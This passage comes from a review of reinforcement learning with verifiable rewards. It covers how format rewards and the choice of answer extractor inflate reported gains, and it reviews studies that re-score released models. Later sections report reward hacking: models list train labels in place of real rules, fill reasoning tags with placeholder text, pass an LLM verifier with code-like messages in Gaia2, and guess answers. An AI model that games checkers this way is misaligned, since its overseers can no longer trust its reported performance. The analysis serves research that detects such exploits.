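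| Extractor | Precision | Recall | Accuracy after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct number anywhere in the response | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Last number | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| Number inside answer tags | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The last-number extractor was the most accurate grader but produced the worst model. This would be important if it held up, but the experiment used one seed, and the gap between 0.46 and 0.32 is seven questions. The ranking also changed when the experimenter sampled responses instead of always taking the most likely next token. The fall to 0.025 is harder to dismiss as noise, since accuracy stayed at or below 0.060 at all five checks after training began. It is unknown whether this fall would happen again with another seed or a larger model.

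Zeng and colleagues found a similar problem in models of more typical size. They compared their standard reward, which gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and no reward for format, with a version that gave −1 to any response without the required format, such as a boxed answer. Under the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. The same model improved from 39.7% to 79.2% on GSM8K with the standard reward.

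Zeng and colleagues argue that the format penalty punishes correct attempts by models that can't yet follow the format. For example, a group of eight responses might contain two correct answers outside a box, two wrong answers inside one, and four wrong answers outside. If the checker can read unboxed answers and rewards only correctness, the two correct responses get an advantage of +1.73. If it gives 0 to anything unboxed, all eight rewards are 0 and the group has no effect on training. With the penalty, and assuming a boxed wrong answer still earns 0, the two boxed wrong answers get +1.73 and the correct ones get −0.58, so the policy learns to box wrong answers.

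That arithmetic explains Llama's results better than those of Qwen2.5-7B, which followed the format from the start and therefore rarely received the penalty. Qwen's accuracy still declined later in training, and its reasoning became shorter.

Some recent training recipes still reward format directly. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (2026) uses a GSM8K reward that adds 2.0 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a whole number, up to 1.0 for matching a loose and a strict template, and 0.125 for each well-placed tag. With four tags, a wrong whole-number answer in the correct format earns 2.0 out of a possible 4.0. A correct answer in the same format earns twice as much, so the policy still has an incentive to solve the problem after it has learned the format.

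### When a format reward reveals ability and when it displaces it

The results conflict partly because the experiments extract answers differently. A strict extractor counts every newly marked answer as an improvement, while a last-number extractor gives no credit for the marker. In the small Qwen experiment, rewarding tagged answers raised accuracy from 0.100 to 0.270 when answers were read from the tags, but only from 0.265 to 0.282 when the last number was taken as the answer. The fall to 0.025, however, happened because the answers themselves got worse.

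The rest depends on what the policy does differently when it writes the marker. This applies the conditional advantage from Egashira and colleagues' work on keywords to format. If marked responses are more often correct than unmarked ones, rewarding the marker also makes the better method more common. But if the easiest way to produce the marker is to skip the working, the reward makes skipping more common, which may be what happened to the 0.5B model.

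Shao and colleagues' results for OLMo2-7B-SFT are the best evidence that the effect of a format reward on accuracy depends on the solution method the model learns along with the format. The model wrote code in 98% of its responses, but was right only 21% of the time with code and 40% without it. The format reward lowered its MATH-500 score. When the reward also required that the response not contain "python", the score rose by 8.9 points. The same restriction had eliminated Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain, although both models learned to use a box. The role of the solution method also explains how rewarding the word "python" could help Qwen2.5-Math in these experiments and ruin the models that Egashira and colleagues trained on decimal sums.

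A format reward can also raise accuracy and then lower it in the same run. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 71.4% after 150 steps of being rewarded for boxing its answers, but only about 63% after 300. The reward didn't favour right answers over wrong ones, so it couldn't keep accuracy at its peak once the model had switched to its better method. A reward that requires both the marker and the correct answer doesn't have this weakness, although its early gains may come mostly from better formatting. In Chang and colleagues' longer runs, lenient accuracy kept improving with more training.

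## Re-scoring released models with a second extractor

A researcher can measure a format gain without training a model, because many labs have released both a base model and its trained successor. The researcher generates answers from both models and scores the stored text with two different extractors. The answers stay the same, so any change in the measured improvement comes from the extractor.

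Lyu applied this design to models that were trained on mathematics and also score higher on general multiple-choice tests. Researchers often conclude from such gains that what the models learned transfers. Lyu asked how much of the gain comes from where the model writes its answer.

### Two gains from the same outputs

One question in ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, asks for a runner's average speed. Qwen2.5-7B and the version of it that Zeng and colleagues released with SimpleRL-Zoo both choose the correct option, B. Qwen2.5-7B ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s.", while the SimpleRL-Zoo model ends with `\boxed{B}`. An extractor that looks only for boxed answers misses Qwen2.5-7B's correct answer.

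Over 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the box-only extractor shows an improvement of 30.6 points. An extractor that also accepts an answer stated in the text shows 9.8 points on the same outputs. Lyu calls these the *reported gain* and the *fixed-extractor gain*:

$$G_h = T_h - B_h, \qquad G_f = T_f - B_f$$

Here $T$ and $B$ are the accuracies of the trained and base models. The subscript $h$ marks an extractor copied from public training or evaluation code, and $f$ marks Lyu's own extractor, which applies the same rules to both models. The *format gain* is $G_h - G_f$, and the *format share* is the format gain divided by the reported gain. In this example, they are 20.8 points and 68%.

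The fixed extractor looks for a letter in a box, then after a phrase such as "the answer is", then in a few other places, such as a line containing only the letter. If it finds nothing, Lyu counts the question as wrong instead of skipping it, because skipping hard questions would raise the extractor's accuracy.

Other extractors give very different gains on these same outputs.

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain |
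|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | box, then stated answers in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | a line of the form "Answer: X" | −1.8 |

The 9.8-point gain measured with the fixed extractor is probably too high. That extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 responses, compared with only 7 of the trained model's. Qwen2.5-Math's extractor found a correct answer in 43 of the base model's 56, mostly because the model had written out the whole option on its own line. If the 1.0-point gain measured with Qwen2.5-Math's extractor is closer to the truth, the format share in this example is about 97%, not 68%.

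### The pooled result for four 7B pairs

Lyu pooled results from four model pairs on ARC-Challenge and two tests of knowledge across many subjects, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Two pairs start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with different trained successors, and the other two start from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The mean gain was 22.5 points with the copied extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. The format share was 82%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 87%.

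Among multiple-choice responses in which the fixed extractor found an answer, 58.3% of those from the trained models contained a box, compared with 26.6% of those from the base models. The difference was larger on questions where neither model reached the token limit (81.9% against 34.7%), so responses cut off by the limit don't explain it.

The 82% covers 46 comparisons, each of one pair of models on one benchmark with one prompt and one copied extractor. Lyu included a comparison only if the reported gain was clearly positive and the fixed extractor could read enough of both models' responses. Selecting for large reported gains could inflate the format share, because a large format gain makes a large reported gain more likely. The table gives the format share under this and other choices.

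| Change to the analysis | Format share |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Include every readable comparison with a non-zero reported gain | 75% |
| Use only the prompt that asks for a box | 79% |
| Use only the prompt that adds no format request | 86% |
| Replace the fixed extractor with language-model readers | 77% |
| Use only Qwen2.5-Math's extractor for the reported gain | 56% |

Asking the models to box their answers reduces the format share because the base models then box more often. The reduction is small, since the trained models still box more often than the base models with the same prompt.

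The language-model readers are a check on the fixed extractor, which Lyu wrote for this study. Two Claude models read 2,720 of the responses and reported which option each had chosen, and a third settled disagreements. None of them was shown the answer key or told which model had written a response. When the fixed extractor found a letter, the readers found the same letter 98.6% of the time.

In about a tenth of the responses, the readers found an answer that the fixed extractor had missed. These answers were more often correct for the trained models, so the real gain from training was larger by the readers' count. The result was inconclusive under the rule Lyu had set in advance for agreement between the readers and the extractor, because the sample was too small. But the readers' interval for the format share of the reported gain is 70% to 85%, so most of the gain is format gain by their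 count too. No person has checked the responses.

### Why the 82% does not apply everywhere

Box-only extractors account for 89% of the total reported gain, as the last row of the table shows. Lyu copied them from code for mathematics and applied them to multiple-choice tests, although the source repositories do not use them for those tests. The format gain should be smaller in an evaluation that also reads letters in the text. The three Qwen pairs contribute 98.5% of the total reported gain, so the study shows little about other model families.

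Lyu also didn't reproduce any published score, but one comparison suggests how a published gain might arise. The table shows the MMLU accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo successor.

| Source of the score | Base model | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by Zeng and colleagues | 38.0% | 56.6% | +18.6 |
| Lyu's outputs, box-only extractor | 24.0% | 55.8% | +31.8 |
| Lyu's outputs, fixed extractor | 53.6% | 57.4% | +3.8 |

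The trained model's scores differ by less than 2 points between extractors, while the base model's differ by almost 30. The size of the gain therefore depends mainly on how well the evaluation extracts the base model's answers. But this doesn't show that the published gain is mostly due to format, because Zeng and colleagues used different prompts and sampling settings. They built their evaluation on Qwen2.5-Math's code, whose extractor gives a 12-point loss on Lyu's outputs, so none of these scorings reproduces the published result.

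A format gain is possible in most published results of this kind. Lyu looked at 18 recent releases, which reported 17 sets of multiple-choice results outside the training domain. For 13 of these sets, the researchers extracted answers from generated text. One set came from comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to each option, which involves no extraction and so cannot produce a format gain. The releases did not state the method used for the other three.

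### Mathematics and larger models

On MATH-500 and GSM8K, Lyu found almost no format gain with the box-only extractors. Both the base and the trained models put 96% to 97% of their readable answers in a box, so training had little room to raise that share. Over eight comparisons, the gains added up to 77.8 points with each box-only extractor and 76.8 points with the fixed extractor.

The flexible version of verl's GSM8K function, which takes the last number in the response, instead understated the total gain by more than a quarter. It showed a gain of 50.8 points, while the fixed extractor showed 69.4.

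This seems to conflict with the large format gains that Chang and colleagues found on GSM8K, but their extractor required four hash signs, which their untrained models often left out. They also scored OLMo-2-7B with two strict extractors and three lenient ones. The strict and lenient scores were about 16 points apart before training, but all five were within about a tenth of a point of each other afterwards. When the model always took the most likely next token, the strict score rose by 18 to 19 points in three training runs and the lenient score by only 2 to 3. Format gains can therefore appear in mathematics too, when the extractor requires a marker that the base model does not already use.

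Lyu's result also did not hold for a larger pair of models, Qwen2.5-32B and a successor trained with DAPO. The format share was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Before generating these outputs, Lyu had written that a share below 40% would mean the main result applied only to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

Most of the difference comes from where the two models write their answers. The 32B base model boxed its answer in 99.2% of responses when instructed to, while the trained model did so in only 14.8% when given a prompt without that instruction. Scale may matter because larger models follow format instructions better, but this pair also differs from the others in training recipe and lab. One pair isn't enough to separate these explanations.

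### When a looser reader finds a larger gain

Re-scoring can also increase a measured gain. *TRACE* (2026) describes agents trained to find the root cause of a problem and report it in a fixed data structure. It scores their saved outputs twice, once with a parser that requires the complete structure and once with a looser parser that needs only the parts containing the diagnosis.

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 14.0% to 31.7% under the strict parser and from 15.9% to 43.4% under the looser one. The strict parser missed about 10 points of the gain because the trained model often gave a diagnosis that could be scored but left out or garbled other required fields. The choice of parser made no difference for a version that had first been trained on worked examples.

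The second extractor can also fail. In a pilot on 100 questions with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy measured with Lyu's fixed extractor fell 19 points after training. The extractor found 80 of the base model's answers but only 53 of the trained model's, and it counted the missing ones as wrong. This caused the measured loss, since accuracy among the extracted answers was slightly higher after training, at 75.5% against 73.8%. A second extractor is informative only if it finds answers about equally often for both models, so the extraction rate for each model needs to be reported with the gain.

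### Three scorers for Qwen3

A similar comparison on harder mathematics shows that the answer comparison step matters as well as extraction. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a post by the developers of a training method called CRISP, re-scored Qwen3's responses to MATH-500 with these scorers:

- Scorer A looks for "Answer:" in the last 300 characters and compares strings after normalising them.
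- Scorer B does the same but also accepts a box if it finds no "Answer:" line.
- Scorer C is Math-Verify with its default extraction, which compares answers symbolically.

The prompt specified an "Answer:" line, but Qwen3 had learned to put its answer in a box and often omitted the line. The same Qwen3-8B responses had an accuracy of 18.6% under scorer A, 78.2% under B and 96.4% under C.

The developers attribute the 18.2-point difference between scorers B and C to symbolic comparison. For example, scorer B rejects $2\sqrt{2}$ when the reference answer is $\sqrt{8}$, and scorer C accepts it. But scorer C also extracts answers differently, so some of the difference may come from extraction.

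CRISP trains a model to reason more briefly by having it imitate the answers it gives when asked to be concise. This training also changed how the model wrote its answers, even though it is not reinforcement learning. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy before and after 100 steps of training.

| Model and scorer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, scorer A | 18.6% | 85.0% | +66.4 |
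| Qwen3-8B, scorer B | 78.2% | 85.7% | +7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, scorer C | 96.4% | 93.0% | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, scorer A | 35.1% | 84.2% | +49.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, scorer B | 71.7% | 84.6% | +12.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, scorer C | 94.5% | 91.0% | −3.5 |

CRISP appears to greatly improve the model's mathematics under scorer A but to slightly worsen it under scorer C. Part of the decline under scorer C is also an extraction error. After training, the model more often wrote a plain "Answer:" line with no box, and Math-Verify's default settings failed to extract some of those answers, such as names and letters.

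The developers therefore added a second pass that puts the "Answer:" text in a box and checks it again. This added 3.2 points to the trained 8B model and 5.5 points to the trained 14B model, but at most 0.7 points to either model before training. With the second pass, the 8B model's loss shrinks to less than a point and the 14B model's loss becomes a gain of 1 to 2 points. The drawback of accepting a response if either pass succeeds is that a model that gives two different answers gets two chances to be right.

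### Base models with low published scores

Most published papers don't include the stored responses that re-scoring needs. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu used a rougher method on seven well-known papers about reinforcement learning for language models. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with scores from the model's developers or from a standardised evaluation. In most of the papers, the untrained model's score was well below these other scores. In several, even the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in the developers' or standardised evaluation.

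For example, Shao and colleagues started from a MATH-500 score about 15 points below the standardised figure of 64.3%. Measured from the higher baseline, the gain from the format reward disappears, the gain from the coin-flip reward falls to 6.5 points, and the gain from correct rewards falls by about half, to 14.2 points.

These subtractions compare a trained model under one evaluation with an untrained model under another. A better evaluation might add 15 points to both models, which would leave the gain unchanged. When a reader raised this objection, Chandak and colleagues agreed that it would be better to re-evaluate all the models in the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released the trained models. They ask researchers to publish trained models and individual responses so that the results can be properly re-scored. They also acknowledge that some of the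 developers' scores came from prompts with worked examples, so comparing them with scores from prompts without examples is not entirely fair.

Lyu's MMLU results make the objection less worrying, since the better extractor added about 30 points to the base model's score and under 2 to the trained model's. But the results also suggest that extraction explains little of the dispute about MATH-500, where nearly all of the base models' readable answers were already in a box. Chandak and colleagues list other possible causes, including the prompt, the sampling temperature and the limit on response length.

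A finding by the criticised researchers, the Spurious Rewards team, supports the prompt explanation. Their *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt of meaningless filler text raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, similar to the disputed gap. This finding is not a direct reply to the essay, and it doesn't settle how much the trained models would improve under a better prompt.

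In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) asked whether training lets a model solve questions that its base model never solves, even in thousands of attempts. They changed the evaluation before comparing the models to try to avoid an unfairly low baseline. If the checker can't parse the base model's correct answers, those questions will look as if only the trained model can solve them.

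On Reasoning Gym puzzles, the base model often used the wrong answer format, while its successor, ProRL, had trained on Reasoning Gym data and generally used the right one. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and made the extractor accept answers in boxes as well as in answer tags. They also cleaned up answers for particular tasks, reducing "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" to the part after the equals sign for a factorisation puzzle and removing the spaces between letters for a palindrome puzzle.

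Large differences remained after these changes. ProRL produced a valid palindrome on 92% of first attempts, compared with 15% for the base model. It solved 96% of hard graph-colouring puzzles, while the base model solved 12%. On the easier factorisation puzzles, the base model already scored 98%. Wu and colleagues suggest that, on some tasks, better formatting may still explain part of the improvement from training.

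Their changes can't be used to calculate a format share, because they report no scores from before the clean-up and the new prompts also changed the responses. They also applied some steps only to the base model, such as rewriting the reference fractions in LaTeX for a dice puzzle. That may be harmless if it only puts the references and responses in the same notation, but Lyu avoids the risk by applying the same rules to both models.

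More lenient extraction can also make a model appear to solve questions it never solves when it gets many attempts. If a checker wrongly accepted one response in 10,000, such a question would have a 56% chance of counting as solved over 8,192 attempts, the largest number that Wu and colleagues used in mathematics.

### Better answers and better reasoning

A gain can survive re-scoring without reflecting better reasoning. In one of Lyu's pilots, on MMLU with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the format share was only 31% under a different prompt, leaving 12.4 points of apparent improvement in the answers. But the base model had stated no readable answer in 45% of its responses, compared with 24% for the trained model. Where the fixed extractor could read an answer, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 55.8% and 56.7%. Most of the remaining gain came from stating an answer more often, which a model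 might do because it finishes its reasoning or because it has learned to guess.

Re-scoring can also miss a real improvement. After training, a model may choose the same option on a four-option question but reach it by sounder reasoning. An extractor that reads only the final letter can't detect this change, because a lucky guess and a correct derivation receive the same score.

Detecting such changes requires reading the reasoning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compares solutions from base and trained models step by step. One check covers 40 cases in which the base model solved a problem in five to seven of eight attempts and the trained model did so more often. In 12 of them, the two models' solutions differed only in the form of the answer or in how the grader scored it. In another 26, the trained model's solution contained a decisive step, and in every case the base model had used the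 same step correctly in at least one successful attempt. (The remaining two steps turned out not to be decisive.)

The pattern was similar on harder problems, which the base model had solved in only one to four of its attempts. All 26 decisive steps there also appeared in the base model's failed attempts. In 17 cases the base model stated the step without carrying it through, and in the other nine it used the step correctly but made a mistake elsewhere. Training seems to have made the models more reliable at using steps the base model could already produce, rather than changing their format or giving them a new way of reasoning.

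## Reported cases of models exploiting a checker

Egashira and colleagues chose the word "python" as a trigger and rewarded it. In ordinary training nobody chooses a trigger, so a policy can exploit a checker only if it finds, by chance, a weakness that the designers overlooked. The best-documented case involves logic puzzles about trains and includes a control run without the weakness.

### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

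Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used a benchmark called SLR-Bench, which describes a set of trains and their cars. Some trains go east and the others go west, and the model has to write a short logical rule that explains the difference. In the smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car, which looks like this as a logic program:

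`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`

The same rule can be written in many equivalent ways, so comparing it with a stored reference string would reject a lot of correct answers. The checker instead runs the rule on the trains in the question and tests whether every train gets the right label. But `eastbound(train0).` also passes, even though it only repeats a label given in the question and implies nothing about any other train.

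Helff and colleagues detect this shortcut by giving every train and car a new name, leaving the colours and other attributes unchanged, and running the same answer on the renamed puzzle. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails because the puzzle no longer contains a train called train0. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one. The test needs only the model's final output, so it also works on closed models.

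They gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels, with one attempt per puzzle. The table covers the hardest level. Its last column adds the shortcuts to the genuine solutions, which gives the score the original checker would report.

| Model | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts, out of 250 | Accepted by the original checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
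| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 30% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 1% |

The original check would rate GPT-5 Nano much higher than GPT-5 on these puzzles, although Nano solved almost none of them. GPT-5 Mini took more shortcuts when it was allowed more reasoning, but it also found many more real rules.

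Some shortcuts were plain lists of trains. Others presented the list as a rule, in which a train goes east if it has one of several named cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal the exploit. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asks for a rule, so the model writes its list as one.

Every shortcut came from a model that Helff and colleagues class as trained with RLVR. However, they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, which weakens this evidence, and one of those models, GPT-5 Nano, accounts for 368 of the 500 shortcuts in their results. Among the open models, whose training method is known, two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had a longer run of the same training as OLMo-3 32B, took 13 in 1,000 puzzles. The additional training may have produced these shortcuts, but 13 cases are limited evidence for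 that.

The training experiment is much better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model twice, for about 500 steps each time, changing only the checker. With the original checker, the reward and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. When the reward came from the renamed puzzles instead, the gap stayed near zero throughout, so renaming removes the incentive for the shortcut as well as exposing it.

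This is a plateau in Egashira and colleagues' terms, and the run would have looked healthy to anyone watching only the reward. The matched runs show that training with this check can produce this shortcut. They cover one kind of puzzle, one fairly small model and one run per checker, so they can't show how often it happens elsewhere. The fix also doesn't transfer directly to mathematics. A rule should hold whatever the trains are named, but a final answer of 72 is right for only one question and contains nothing to rename.

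### Filler between the tags, and code in place of an answer

Two other cases come from developers who noticed a problem while they were building something else, and fixed it.

*Logic-RL* (2025), a report on reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, required the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its conclusion between another. Under the early rules, some responses skipped the reasoning, and others repeated the question or wrote a phrase like "thinking process here" in its place. That phrase closely resembles the placeholder "reasoning process here", which the prompt shows between the tags. Similarly, a policy trained by Egashira and colleagues learned to repeat "reason step by" from its prompt.

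The developers refined their rules over several rounds. The final version gives a format score of 1 for the correct format and −1 for anything else, and checks the answer only if the format is correct. They also recommend ending the prompt with the opening tag of the reasoning section, which makes the format easier for an untrained model to follow. This should also make the section harder to skip, because the response starts inside it.

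These rules control where the text goes. Pattern matching can't detect whether the text is reasoning, so a model that fills the reasoning section with nonsense loses reward only if its answers get worse. The account shows that the behaviours occurred under loose rules, but not how much they reduced accuracy.

The second case comes from *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work in a simulated phone with apps such as email, messages and calendars. The checker compares every action that changes something with an expected action. Fields such as an email's identifier must match exactly, while a language model judges free text such as the body of a message.

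In the benchmark's search tasks, the agent only has to send the user one message with the answer, so whether it passes depends almost entirely on how the model verifier judges that message. When Froger and colleagues used the checker as a reward, the agent learned to fill the message with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. In one task, the agent had to find which contact appeared in the most calendar events. Its message contained template code for looping through the events instead of a name. The verifier wrongly accepted such messages.

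Froger and colleagues added a second, task-independent judgement of the message's style, which stopped the exploit in follow-up training runs. They don't report how often the exploit occurred before the fix, so its share of the reward is unknown. The published checker agrees with human labels on 98% of 450 trajectories, compared with 72% for a verifier that uses only a language model. The follow-up runs are better evidence that the fix worked, because a checker can do well on a fixed set of trajectories and still fail against a policy trained against it.

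This checker failed outside its exact-match part. A string comparison would have rejected the template code, but also many correct messages with unexpected wording.

### Right answers reached by the wrong method

In the train puzzles, the checker accepted answers that failed the task as the prompt stated it. People sometimes also use "hacking" for cases where the checker correctly accepts the final answer but they object to how the model reached it, which an answer checker can't detect.

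In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this happens. They call a solution hacked if it reaches the correct answer but uses a search, a guess or a remembered formula in place of the step the question was meant to test. In one example, the model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope with no natural length. It got stuck on the tension analysis, wrote that it remembered the answer was a parabola, which is correct, and added a two-line justification.

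One study collected 3,528 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from eleven models and had a panel of language models judge the method used in each. The panel flagged 8.2% of correct answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 21.2% from Claude Opus 4.7 and 44.1% from GPT-4.1, the weakest model in the set. The flagged share was 2.2% on easy problems and 37.4% on the hardest benchmark.

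I would not lean heavily on the exact percentages.

 

The panel agreed with expert labels on about three quarters of a 300-solution sample, in which a single expert labeled each solution. Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the hacks that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean solutions. That reasoning fails when hacks are rare. If 10 of 100 correct answers were hacked, the panel would flag about 6 of them, along with 15 clean solutions. The false-alarm rate is probably lower outside the expert sample, which deliberately included many suspicious solutions, but the figures could still be too high or too low.

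Some of the labels are also debatable. One of the paper's main examples asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied the candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model used a search instead of the intended derivation. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proves that the answer is right, and a designer who wanted correct mathematics might accept it.

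Their test of correctness is also loose. It accepts any numerical answer within 5% of the reference, which is 500 times the tolerance that let Xin's cascade accept off-by-one answers. Some of the guesses they count as correct may only be close to the reference.

The study involves no training, so it can't show that RLVR causes any of this. Ren and colleagues offer that idea as a conjecture, "without claiming causality". They argue that a final-answer reward gives a model nothing for giving up, whereas a guess is sometimes rewarded. In their prompting experiment on a set of hard problems, the strictest prompt forbade shortcuts and let the models decline to answer. Flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the models declined 22.5% of the time. The share of answers that were both correct and clean dropped only from 34.7% to 31.3%. A final-answer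 reward would penalise the more candid behaviour, because it would reflect the loss in accuracy but not the drop in flagged solutions.

Other results in the paper fit the conjecture less well. Newer GPT and Gemini models took fewer shortcuts than older ones. Claude Opus followed the same trend until version 4.8, when its share rose from 20.4% to 35.2%. If training on final answers steadily increased guessing, newer models should guess more, unless something else in their training offsets it. A direct test would be to train matched models with and without a penalty for unsupported steps.

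### Wrong programs that training did not amplify

A policy can earn reward from a checker's weakness throughout training without learning to exploit it. In the clearest example, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the unit tests' false positives did not grow during training. The study's analysis plan was preregistered, which makes it harder to select a striking result afterwards.

The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version has about 105 additional tests per problem. One group of models trained on the original tests and the other on the additional ones, with the same 250 problems, random seeds and amount of compute. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five seeds and 400 steps per group.

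The models trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more reward during training. They scored only 0.20 points lower on 292 held-out problems graded with the additional tests. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the planned margin of 1.5.

The policy received a good deal of reward for programs with real bugs, but not all of the extra reward came from bad code. The study examined all 2,821 responses that passed the original tests and failed the additional ones, and found that 47.6% were actually wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as a faulty additional test or a time limit. The share of wrong programs was 68.8% in the first version of the audit and fell as a human reviewer examined more of the evidence.

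In about 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted response, depending on the model family, every accepted program failed the additional tests. GRPO then gave all of the positive advantage to those programs, which should have reinforced the bugs.

Yet 9 of the 11 recurring errors were at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among those of the trained models, so training did not spread them. An audit before training could therefore predict on which problems wrong programs would be rewarded. The audit took 16 samples per problem from the untrained model and flagged problems where a program passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. During training, 45.9% of accepted responses on flagged problems were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

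Li and colleagues found that a wrong answer spreads more easily when it passes on many questions, which may explain why these errors didn't spread. A buggy program that passes three tests for one problem is usually useless on the next, and all 55 wrong programs with the largest recurring error were different. Listing the eastbound trains, by contrast, works on every train puzzle. This comparison is only suggestive, since the two studies also differ in their tasks and models.

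The null result is limited because training improved the models by only two or three points on held-out MBPP problems and by less than two on a second dataset, which left little improvement for a bad reward to spoil. A gap of 0.75 points would still be about a third of the average gain. On the held-out problems that the audit had flagged, the models trained on the original tests finished 1.6 points behind, which hints at damage. But five problems accounted for 60% of that gap, and it did not clearly appear in the other two model families. Larger models, or models trained for longer, could find exploits that these models missed.

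### How common exploits are

Weaknesses in checkers are easy to find when someone looks for them. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack that found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. They also cite exploit rates between 0% and 22.3% for 13 frontier models on tool-use tasks graded by scripts. Neither result measures how often models exploit checkers during training. The first comes from a deliberate search for weaknesses, and the leaky-test experiment shows that a policy can train for hundreds of steps with an exploitable test without exploiting it more often.

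The training literature contains far fewer cases of a model exploiting a weakness in fixed rules that researchers had not planted. Of the 16 training studies that Gupta and Joshi summarize, only one, the train experiment, had a policy exploit a natural weakness in a deterministic checker that it could not modify. In four others the policy exploited a model that supplied the reward, and in two more it could overwrite the code that graded it.

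That count is a poor estimate of how often exploits happen, because both exploits and uneventful runs can go unreported. Developers who find a problem early may fix it without writing about it. *Logic-RL* and *Gaia2* describe their cases only briefly, in reports about something else, and other teams may never have written theirs down. An exploit can also go unnoticed, as it would have in the train experiment without the renamed puzzles. On the other hand, a dramatic exploit makes a better paper than a run in which nothing went wrong. The laboratories that train the largest models publish little about their graders, so nobody outside them can count the runs in which an exploit could have occurred.

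In each of these cases, the model could earn reward without doing what the developers wanted. The train checker tested labels when the task was to find a rule, the format rule tested tags when the developers wanted reasoning, and the *Gaia2* agent needed only a language model's approval. No policy in these cases found a wrong mathematical answer that an ordinary comparison accepts. Such answers exist, as the off-by-one tolerance shows, but most are specific to one question or require nearly all the work of solving it. Exploits of this kind are therefore probably uncommon in mathematics with a good answer key, and more likely where a checker accepts the same easy response to many questions.

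## Training runs in which a model re-checks rejected answers

One mathematics question asks whether a stopped clock or a clock that is a minute slow is right more often. The reference answer is a full sentence about the stopped clock, so a rule-based checker rejects the answer `stopped`. A language model can recognise that the two agree, so several teams have added a model verifier as a second stage that checks only the answers the rules reject. An answer earns the reward if either stage accepts it. This *hybrid* design has raised accuracy by a few points in some training runs and ruined other runs.

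### Re-judging 226,000 rejected answers

The 38.5% figure mentioned earlier comes from an audit in *TinyV*. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote four responses to each problem in Big-Math, a dataset of more than 250,000 problems. The audit covered the 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but were rejected by Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then judged each answer against the question and reference answer. Both judged 87,000 of the answers correct, or 38.5%.

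The abstract wrongly describes this as a share of all model-generated responses. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million, so the 87,000 are under 9% of the total. If nearly all the responses contained a box, Prime Verifier's false negative rate was about 10%.

Differences in wording caused the most rejections, as when the reference is "Any odd number of participants" and the model answers "odd". Formatting came second, and notation, such as writing $k < -5$ for the interval $(-\infty, -5)$, came third. Better string cleaning would fix many of the formatting failures but few of the wording ones.

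The developers checked 200 of the 87,000 answers by hand and found one mistake, which suggests that few of the answers both models accepted are wrong. The check doesn't show how many correct answers the models missed, so the true share could be higher than 38.5%. But the developers' standard of correctness is lenient. Their examples of wrongly rejected answers include 1.3% for a reference of 1.27% and 85.71 for 600/7, both of which a designer who wants exact answers would reject.

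### What TinyV recovered in training

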